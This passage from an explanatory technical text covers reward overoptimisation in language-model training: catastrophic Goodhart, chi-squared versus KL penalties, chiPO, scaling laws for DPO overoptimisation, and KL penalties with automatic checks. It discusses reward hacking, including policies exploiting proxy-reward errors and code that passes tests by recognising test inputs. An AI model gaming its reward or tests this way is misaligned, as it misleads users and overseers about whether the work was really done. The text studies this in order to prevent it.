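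If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a small KL divergence can hardly change its average, so almost all the extra proxy reward must come from the error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Despite the name, the result is only that the policy ends up no better than the reference model.

The outcome is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The weight exp(proxy/β) is then the product of exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β), so tilting changes the distributions of the true reward and the error separately. The policy's average true reward is the same as if it had been trained on the true reward with the same β, but its KL divergence is larger because tilting also shifts the error.

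The proxy's error must be independent of true quality, not just average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for responses whose quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the rest it has an error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors, so as selection on the proxy gets stronger, average quality eventually returns to where it started.

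Kwa and colleagues examined open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 chat responses looked roughly normal, and its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The best sequence they found in a search for unusually high rewards was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual cause of overoptimisation, at least in models like these. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains the falls that Gao and colleagues measured.

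### A penalty on the ratio itself

A KL penalty charges a response by the logarithm of how much likelier it has become. The χ² divergence, which measured the gain from a round of filtering in an earlier section, uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π || π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely has a log-ratio of only 6.9. In the heavy-tailed example, moving from rewards above 1,000 to rewards above a million reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the χ² divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million.

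It also gives a guarantee that needs only the typical size of the proxy's error on the reference model's responses. Let e(y) be the proxy reward minus the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[e] − E_{π_ref}[e] ≤ √χ²(π || π_ref) × SD(e)

where SD(e) is the standard deviation of the error under the reference model. The left side is the part of the proxy gain that is not real, so a policy with a small χ² divergence can't gain much from the proxy's errors. A small KL divergence gives no such assurance, since the error in the heavy-tailed example can have a standard deviation below 1.

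Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, state a guarantee of this kind using the correlation c between the proxy and true rewards under the reference model:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/c) [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − c²) χ²)]

σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference model. In the example where C contains a mistake, c is 0.25. At β = 2, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.017, and the actual gain is 0.022. At β = 1, it allows a loss of up to 0.0084, and the actual loss is 0.0081. In practice, developers don't know c. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, notes that the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weak.

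Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to preference data. Their method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to penalising both the KL and χ² divergences. They keep the KL part because a pure χ² penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the DPO derivation.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, training with a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. The mixed penalty lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. Huang and colleagues use the lower limit to prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might choose.

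In one example, the reference model gives a safe response half the time and, rarely, a worthless one. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. With 1,000 comparisons, the worthless response has a probability of one in 2,000 and may never appear in the data, so the fitted reward model may wrongly give it a reward of 1. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy then gives the worthless response 96% of the time, compared with about 0.5% with the mixed penalty.

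The penalty also holds back rare responses that really are better. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a million, a factor of 11 raises it only to 11 in a million, while a factor of 22,000 would raise it to about 2%. The best β for χPO depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, which developers can't measure directly. For long responses, the ratio is a product over many tokens, so an estimate of its average from samples can be very noisy.

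In experiments, the main benefit was protection against a badly chosen β or too much training. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise and measured how often a judge preferred its summaries to a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
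| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. The same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, which partly explains the differences in the other rows. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in RLHF, each at its best strength, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the untrained policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the choice between them made little difference.

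Laidlaw and colleagues argue that, for systems that act over many steps, the KL penalty should compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its choices in each one. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original policy in its choices but let patients' glucose drift far out of the healthy range. Comparing choices alone is equivalent to comparing both for a chatbot that writes a single response, but it may not be for agents that use tools.

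### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its results can also get worse as the KL divergence grows. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two variants: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

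With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised soonest, and IPO was the least affected of the three losses. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of their best-of-n formula, also fitted well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't determine its exact form.

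Longer summaries were part of the problem, but correcting for length did not remove it. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was closely related to the win rate. Because the loss barely constrains responses outside the dataset, a policy can fit the comparisons better while writing worse summaries. To decide when to stop training, developers therefore need to generate text along the way and have it judged.

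### When an automatic check sets the reward

A reward of 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, and an exact check has no errors to exploit, which removes the main reason for a KL penalty. The penalty still limits how much the policy can improve. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy solves it only 7% of the time. At β = 0.1, it solves it 99.6% of the time, but a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts would be solved only 2% of the time. The penalty therefore holds the policy back most on the hardest problems. It also requires running the reference model over every response.

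Many automatic checks are inexact. A program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, for instance by recognising the test inputs. A weak KL penalty does almost nothing to prevent this. At β = 0.001, a value common in this kind of training, one unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats of KL, so an exploit that gained one unit would still raise the training objective even if the reference model had only a one in 10⁴³⁴ chance of producing it. Improving the tests addresses the problem more directly.

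The better reasons for keeping a penalty concern properties that the check does not measure. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed training on path-finding problems with a reward for valid paths. Without a penalty, the model's paths kept getting less varied even after it solved every training problem. A KL penalty preserved variety and helped on new problems when the starting model was reasonably capable, but sometimes reduced accuracy. The experiments used a one-layer network, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular value of β. A penalty may also steady training when samples are out of date, as in the asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues.

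Published work differs on whether to use a KL penalty. In 2026, Tajwar and colleagues used none in their largest MaxRL experiment, while Yao and colleagues kept one and corrected its gradient. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, released in December 2025, DeepSeek found that the best strength varied by domain and that a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. The same training stage also covered general tasks, where a reward model graded responses against a rubric written for each prompt. Those grades are a learned proxy, so the case for a stronger penalty still applies to them, even when the mathematics problems in the same run need none.
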